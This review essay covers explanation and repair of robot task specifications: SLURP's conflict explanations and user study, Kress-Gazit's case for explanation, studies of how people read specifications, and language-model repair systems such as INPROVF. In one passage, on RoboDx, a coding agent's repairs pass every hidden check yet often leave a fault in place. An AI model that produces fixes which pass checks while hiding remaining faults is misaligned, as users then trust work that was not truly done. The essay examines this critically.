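The restricted areas are all the regions except the lounge, the closet and the kitchen. The robot starts in hall_c and must have its camera on at the next step. By then it can be in hall_c, in one of the two adjoining halls, or in the lounge. The first instruction forbids using the camera in any of the halls, and the second forbids entering the lounge. The robot therefore has no legal first move, whatever the environment does.

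"Avoid the lounge" has nothing to do with cameras, so a user might not suspect it. But removing any one of the four instructions makes the task achievable:

- Without the first, the robot can turn on its camera in the hall.
- Without the second, it can turn on its camera as it moves into the lounge, and stay there.
- Without the third, it can start in the closet with its camera on.
- Without the fourth, it can leave its camera off.

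SLURP expands the first instruction into a separate rule for each of nine restricted areas, and the explanation mentions only the three halls. This is more precise than highlighting the whole sentence, because the user also sees where the conflict occurs. But under "Avoid the lounge", SLURP also lists the requirement that the robot not begin in the lounge, which is superfluous because the robot starts in hall_c.

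In another example, the robot starts in the closet and must carry meals from the kitchen to all six patient rooms without entering a public room. Since hall_c counts as public, the robot can't make all the deliveries. SLURP explains only why the robot can't deliver to room r1, because the analysis addresses one goal at a time. The user doesn't learn whether the other five deliveries are also impossible.

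Lignos and colleagues also state that their system, SLURP, finds only logical causes of failure. It cannot explain why a robot is unable to make a turn if the cause is the robot's *dynamics*, the physical laws that govern its motion. *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026) uses a different formal method to find the part of a mission that is physically impossible, and then uses a language model to explain it. SLURP similarly uses a formal method to find the cause and language software to explain it.

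### Asking the robot what it is doing

SLURP also uses the generation tree while the robot carries out a task. Synthesis labels every state of the controller with the goal the robot is pursuing in it. When the user asks "What are you doing?", SLURP looks up the current goal and follows the tree back to a description in English. If the only instruction is "Follow me", the answer changes as the user moves, because each room has its own goal. The robot can therefore give a more specific answer than the original command.

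Lignos and colleagues suggest that such answers help users trust and understand a robot whose behavior seems odd. Their example is a robot that starts in a hallway, must go to the kitchen and must not enter the dining room. The shortest route runs through the dining room, so the robot takes a longer one through the study. When asked what it is doing, the robot replies, "I'm currently trying to 'visit kitchen'."

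This reply gives the goal but leaves out the rule that caused the detour. The robot would give the same reply if it were taking the direct route through the dining room, so the reply cannot explain why it went through the study. The one-step core that the software already uses in the game could partly fix this by identifying the dining-room rule as the reason the robot did not take the direct route. But a one-step core explains only illegal moves. If the robot avoids a legal move because it would cause trouble later, the solver finds no conflict.

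*Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) presents a method that compares whole courses of action. In its example, a shopping robot cannot afford everything it was told to get. The user can ask about an alternative, and the software works out what the robot would have done and which rules it would have broken. If the robot's actual choice was better, the software answers with a minimal list of broken rules that makes the alternative worse. For the detour, this kind of answer would name the ban on the dining room.

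*Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* reports 90 trials in which users could question a robot at any point during a task. Answers about the past and the future became less accurate the further the time asked about was from the present.

### What the user study measured

Lignos and colleagues tested SLURP in a 3D search-and-rescue video game. Fourteen participants played an operator working with a simulated robot called Junior. After four training scenarios, they had to search fourteen rooms, sending Junior to find and defuse bombs while they themselves rescued hostages and stopped the hostage takers from escaping. The experimenters told them to talk to Junior as they would to a person who needed instructions, and didn't suggest any commands.

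All fourteen completed the scenarios. They gave 628 commands, of which the researchers excluded 69. The excluded commands contained typing errors, were jokes or praise, asked for things the robot could not do in the game, needlessly repeated commands that SLURP had already failed to understand, or were lost to faults in the game software. SLURP understood 526 of the remaining 559, or 94.1%. Counting every excluded command as a failure would lower the figure to about 84%, but that would be too harsh, since praise such as "good job" doesn't ask the robot to do anything.

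In ten of the 33 failures, SLURP mislabeled a word's part of speech, for example by reading "Rescue" in "Rescue the hostages" as a noun. Its language tools were trained mostly on news articles, which contain few commands. Nine failures involved verbs SLURP could not handle, and seven came from shorthand such as "defuse" on its own. The other seven included two commands with an "it" that SLURP could not interpret.

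SLURP's error messages seem to have helped people correct their wording. A participant who told the robot to walk got the reply "Sorry, but I don't know how to walk", and found that "go" or "move" worked instead.

The 94.1% figure may be too high, because the researchers used the system's own responses to label commands automatically as understood. A command that SLURP accepted but misinterpreted could count as a success. The study also did not test whether people understood SLURP's explanations of impossible tasks. Every command that SLURP understood led to a working controller, so none of the commands in the 94.1% required a participant to use a core or the game to repair a task.

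## Kress-Gazit's case for robots that explain themselves

The case for explaining to users why a robot can't achieve a task rests mostly on argument. Kress-Gazit's argument is scattered across reviews, talks and a grant abstract, and is mostly about guarantees.

In the abstract of an early grant, listed in the database Grantome, she argued that people could not trust robots to drive themselves in a real city because there was no guarantee that the robots' high-level behavior would be safe and correct. In an early talk at the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, she said that for every home to have a robot, people should be able to interact with robots easily and "robots must always do as they are told", which they can't do if their orders contradict each other.

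In *Synthesis for Robots*, Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman (2018) call feedback one of the main advantages of synthesis, alongside guarantees. When synthesis fails, software can explain what can go wrong and suggest changes to the task. They add that people often write the specifications and therefore make mistakes in them. Their list of future issues includes "robots that can explain and guarantee their behavior" around people. This is Kress-Gazit's strongest statement on the subject in these texts, and it presents explanation as a research goal rather than an obligation to users.

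*Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), which Kress-Gazit wrote with Eder and thirteen others, is more concerned with trust. *Communications of the ACM* published it in 2021. They argue that engineers who build a formal model must state their assumptions about the robot, the person and the surroundings, which exposes the limits of any guarantee. They also argue that people must perceive a robot as safe before they will trust it, but they do not conclude that robots must explain themselves.

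In a 2026 talk for WPI's *Robotics Engineering Distinguished Speaker Series*, Kress-Gazit asked what role formal methods should play now that robots increasingly learn from data. The talk's abstract does not mention explanation.

Together, these texts support the following argument:

1. People write specifications and make mistakes in them (stated).
2. When synthesis fails, software can produce an explanation or a suggested change (stated).
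3. Every guarantee depends on assumptions about the robot and its surroundings (stated).
4. People trust a robot only if they can see that it behaves safely (stated).
5. Users can understand a formal explanation well enough to correct the specification or judge how far to trust the robot (inferred).
6. Robots should therefore explain their failures and behavior (inferred, since the texts present this only as a goal).

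A robot can also gain trust without explaining itself, by keeping well away from people to show that it is safe. The 2020 article suggests a considerable safety margin for this purpose. So the argument for explanation depends heavily on whether users can understand formal explanations.

### How well people read specifications

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, tested a related belief in *STL*, that people can check a robot's behavior by reading its formal specification. They first reviewed 25 papers that called such specifications interpretable and found that none had tested this on anyone but its own authors. To show how hard specifications can be to read, they quote formulas from earlier papers, including one from Kress-Gazit's 2009 paper with the dogs, cats and mice, although that paper also explained the formula in English.

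They then recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom counted as familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases from a pool of 60. A case showed the starting position in a game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's plans. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can also express times and quantities. Participants saw them as formulas, as indented English or as decision trees, and chose one of three answers:

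- Every plan that meets the specification wins.
- No plan can meet the specification.
- Some plan that meets the specification loses.

They earned $0.67 for each correct answer on top of a $5 fee, and the best scorers could earn a bonus.

On average, participants got 45% right. Random guessing would score 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would score about 50%. Participants tended to err toward "valid". They usually recognized valid specifications but missed most of those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

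Familiarity with formal methods helped a little (its correlation with score was 0.28). Neither English nor decision trees made a detectable difference. Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and those familiar with formal methods were very confident either way.

These results suggest that users shouldn't have to read a whole specification to find conflicts, which supports having software look for them. Nobody in the study received a minimal core, so the results don't show whether people can use one. A user with a core already knows that the specification has a problem and usually has only a few sentences to read.

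The study is more relevant to the next step, when the user has seen a core, changes the specification and has to decide whether the new version expresses what they want. Synthesis can confirm that a controller exists, but not whether the specification allows behavior the user would reject. Siu and colleagues' participants were bad at noticing when a specification allowed such behavior. One of the study's recommendations is to show people example executions together with the specification, and LTLMoP's game already does something similar for failures.

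Research on failures during execution is more encouraging. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) gave non-experts explanations of why a household robot had failed to pick up or place an object. Explanations that included the context of the failure and the robot's earlier actions best helped them identify the problem and a solution. These failures didn't come from contradictory instructions, so the study is only indirect evidence about cores, but it suggests that a core may be too short to be useful on its own.

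### Repairing hide-and-seek

Software can propose a repair instead of explaining a failure. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe methods that search for the closest achievable version of the task, add assumptions about the environment, or change the model of the robot's movements.

Hide-and-seek needs three more assumptions, one for each role. The obvious ones, which rule out *found_target* while the robot is counting, *whistle* while it is hiding, and *been_found* while it is seeking, still allow another deadlock. The environment moves first at each step, so an assumption about its next readings can refer only to the robot's previous role. Suppose the whistle sounds while the robot is counting. The robot has to start seeking at the next step, but the environment can turn on *been_found* at that step because the robot's previous role was counting. The robot then deadlocks because it must both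 go back to counting and keep seeking.

A stricter set of assumptions prevents this:

- □(○whistle ⇒ counting)
- □(○found_target ⇒ seeking)
- □(○been_found ⇒ hiding)

Each signal can now come on only if the robot was in the role that the signal ends one step earlier. If a signal is still on just after the robot changes roles, it only directs the robot to the role it already has. This removes all three conflicts between roles.

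Few users would notice the gap in the obvious version, but synthesis would expose it immediately. An added assumption can also let the robot win by making the assumption false, the problem that *Realizability Is Not Enough* addresses. The robot can't do that here because the environment can always satisfy these three assumptions by leaving the sensors off. But the guarantee now depends on the other player. If a child blows the whistle while the robot is hiding, the controller no longer guarantees anything.

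A repair can also be logically correct but physically impossible. On the map, a robot can enter a room and turn back at the next step, but a fast or heavy robot may not be able to stop in time. Starting in 2014, DeCastro, Kress-Gazit and others developed revisions that account for the robot's dynamics. According to Kress-Gazit and colleagues, some methods in this line of work show the user which physical constraints keep the robot from following its logical plan, and others automatically revise the regions and moves that the planner uses.

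### Asking the user to confirm a repair

The dialogue system that Boteanu, Kress-Gazit and others built in 2017 asks users to approve assumptions through questions such as "Will the blue block remain within reach?" The formula behind this question, □◇observed_cube_blue, requires only that the robot see a blue cube infinitely often. If somebody keeps taking the cube away and bringing it back, the assumption holds, but a user who answers truthfully would say no and so reject a repair that works.

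Boteanu and colleagues evaluated how well their software interpreted instructions, but didn't test whether people understood its questions. They tested the software on the same 60 instructions they had used to train it, and it interpreted 42 correctly.

Rosser, Arkin and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Ambiguity via Dialogue to Correct Unsynthesizable Controllers for Free-Flying Robots*, use a similar method for Astrobee, a robot that flies inside the International Space Station. In their simulation, the robot's map includes three modules (Kibo, Harmony and Columbus) but doesn't show which ones connect. If the software cannot synthesize a controller, it adds one possible connection at a time to a copy of the map. When an addition makes the task achievable, the software asks the user whether that connection exists.

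In one test, the robot was in Kibo. The user told it that Kibo connects to Harmony and then ordered it to go to Columbus. The software asked whether Kibo connects to Columbus, and the user said no. It then asked whether Harmony connects to Columbus, the user said yes, and the robot set off. The software took about five and a half seconds to try the original task and find the first possible repair, and about a second and a half to word each question.

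Rosser and colleagues ran three such scenarios but no user study. Their software can add only one connection at a time, which would be a problem if the robot knew of no connections at all. The only single connection that would get it from Kibo to Columbus is a direct link, which doesn't exist. After the user rejected that link, the software would have nothing left to propose. Telling the user that the robot knew of no way out of Kibo would be more useful, because the user could then supply both missing facts.

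Wrongly confirming an assumption is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one. If the user had wrongly confirmed the direct link, the software would have produced a controller that is correct for a station with a door where the real one has a wall. Siu and colleagues found that people tend to approve specifications too readily. People may also confirm assumptions too readily, though nobody has tested this in either dialogue system.

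### Repairing a robot while it is running

An assumption can also fail during a task, when there may be no time for a conversation. In *INPROVF*, Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) summarize how Kress-Gazit's group has handled such failures. In 2018 Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit synthesized controllers that keep obeying their safety requirements during temporary violations. They also used Raman and Kress-Gazit's failure analysis to help users add assumptions. In 2024 Meng and Kress-Gazit published software that repairs the robot's behavior by creating new skills. It does this by changing the conditions in which existing skills start and end, and it builds on a 2023 repair method by Pacheck and Kress-Gazit.

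In Meng and colleagues' main example, a robot carries a cup between a loading table and an assembly table. The user assumes that the cup becomes full or empty only while it is on a table, and forbids the robot to take an empty cup into the assembly area. While the robot is on its way there, its sensors indicate that the cup is empty. The robot has no skill for turning back halfway, so it needs a new one that returns it to the loading area, where it can put the cup down, wait for somebody to fill it and continue.

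The 2024 software searches for such skills with formal methods alone, which becomes too slow when there are many possible states. INPROVF uses a language model to propose them instead:

1. The model describes the workspace and the original controller's behavior in English.
2. Using these descriptions, the task, the existing skills and the broken assumption, it proposes new skills in a fixed format.
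3. Formal software relaxes the assumption to allow what happened, adds the new skills and checks whether a controller exists.
4. If none exists, the software analyzes the counterstrategy and sends the model an explanation in English. The model can try again up to five times.

For a deadlock, the explanation identifies the safety requirement and the skill that violates it. For example, one proposed skill would have moved the robot into a space that contained a traffic cone. For a livelock, the software finds a group of states that the robot can't leave and lists the goals the robot keeps pursuing without reaching them.

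Meng and colleagues tested INPROVF on twelve violations in two factories, an apartment and an emergency room, with three runs for each violation. Using o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, it found a working repair in 35 of the 36 runs. It succeeded in 20 runs without the English descriptions, and in 26 when the model could retry but received no formal feedback.

Giving a language model explanations of failure therefore improved the repairs considerably. The deadlock analysis uses a check from Raman and Kress-Gazit's 2013 work on explaining failures to people, but there is no comparable figure for how much such explanations help human users.

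In the small factory, INPROVF took 92 seconds on average and the 2024 software took 144. INPROVF's average excludes about 82 seconds for writing the English descriptions, so INPROVF would be slower for the first violation and faster only when it could reuse those descriptions. Its advantage was much clearer in the three larger workspaces, where the 2024 software never finished within its 3,000-second limit. On one violation, Meng and colleagues let the 2024 software run for more than five hours, until the computer ran out of memory. They caution that the comparison may be unfair because the language model ran on faster, heavily optimized hardware and software.

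The formal check treats a skill as a starting condition, some intermediate steps and a result. It guarantees the task only if the new skills match that description in the physical world.

### What a repair can hide

A repair can make a robot work without showing the user what went wrong. Suppose the cup in Meng and colleagues' example emptied because it leaks. The repaired robot could keep taking it back for a refill and spilling the contents on the way. A user who learned that the cup had emptied while the robot was carrying it would probably look for a leak.

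*RoboDx* (2026) measures a similar problem in robot software. Its researchers insert known faults and ask a coding agent to repair the robot. A repair counts as verified if the robot passes every hidden check, including 21 simulated missions. With standard tools, Anthropic's Opus model produced a verified repair on 98 of 100 tasks, but verified repairs often left one of the faults in place. These repairs were to code rather than logical specifications, and they were tested rather than proved correct. Still, a specification can also have several minimal cores, and one added assumption may resolve them all without showing the user how many conflicts there were.

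*Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* goes furthest in removing the need for an explanation. In this 2026 system, the user presses a single button to report that something failed, and a language model infers what went wrong and changes the plan. If the robot picks up the wrong drink, for instance, it looks for the right one. This is convenient when the user can see whether the new plan worked, but otherwise the user has no way to check the model's diagnosis.

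A wrong diagnosis can also stop people from looking for a repair. *Skeptic* (2026) describes two tasks in which an earlier robot-learning method had treated a failure as a physical limit. With a more detailed log of what each action did, specific repairs were identified, such as approaching a bowl from a different direction. Success in new trials rose from zero to 45% on one task and 98% on the other. A failed synthesis is stronger evidence of a limit because it proves that no controller exists, but only for the model of the robot and its surroundings. If the model leaves out a possible approach to the bowl, the task may still be achievable.

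Before a task starts, there is usually time to show the user both the conflict and the proposed assumption, and the user often has information that the software lacks. During a task, it may be safer for the robot to act first and explain afterwards. INPROVF already records the broken assumption and the new skills, so it has most of the information needed to tell the user that the cup emptied on the way and that the robot went back to have it filled.
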